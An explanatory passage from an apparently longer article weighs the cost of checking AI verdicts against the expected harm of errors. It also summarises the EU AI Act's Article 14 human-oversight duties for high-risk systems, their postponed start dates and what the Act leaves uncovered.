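A perfect check would save 90 dollars on average after its 10-dollar cost, but real checks miss some errors. In *Show me the evidence*, participants declined to use 64 percent of wrong verdicts. A check that caught the same share of errors would prevent 64 dollars of expected loss, for a net saving of 54 dollars. It would cost more than it saved only if it missed more than nine errors in ten. If the harm were only 100 dollars, the expected loss would be 2 dollars, less than the cost of the check.

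The 2 percent error rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Error rates are often much higher on difficult factual questions and may be much lower for well-known facts. But the exact rate hardly matters when the possible harm is large. With 5,000 dollars at stake, a check that catches every error pays for itself at any error rate above 0.2 percent.

The sum also omits that the checker spends the 10 dollars, while most of the harm from a false accusation falls on the person accused. If the checker would bear only 5 percent of that harm, or 250 dollars, her expected loss from not checking is 5 dollars, so skipping the check saves her money. This may explain why people who are not especially careless pass on unchecked accusations. Fines and lawsuits can change the calculation by shifting some of the loss to the person who could have prevented it.

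### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight directly, for systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

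Parliament and the member states passed the Act in 2024. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment has since postponed them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. It took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

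Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the errors described here, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. The high-risk list includes software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or helps judges research the facts and the law. It doesn't include a general chatbot that answers "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", even if the answer is harmful, or a lawyer's use of ChatGPT to write a brief. For ordinary chatbots, the Act mainly requires that people know they are dealing with an AI. Holmen's complaint therefore relies on the older data-protection law.

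For the systems it covers, Article 14 requires that people be able to reject a wrong output, but it sets no minimum for how often they should succeed. Participants in *Show me the evidence* had a clear task, the evidence and a button to decline the AI's verdict, but they still used more than a third of its wrong verdicts. A regulator could test oversight at a particular company by slipping known errors into the normal flow of cases and counting how many the staff caught.
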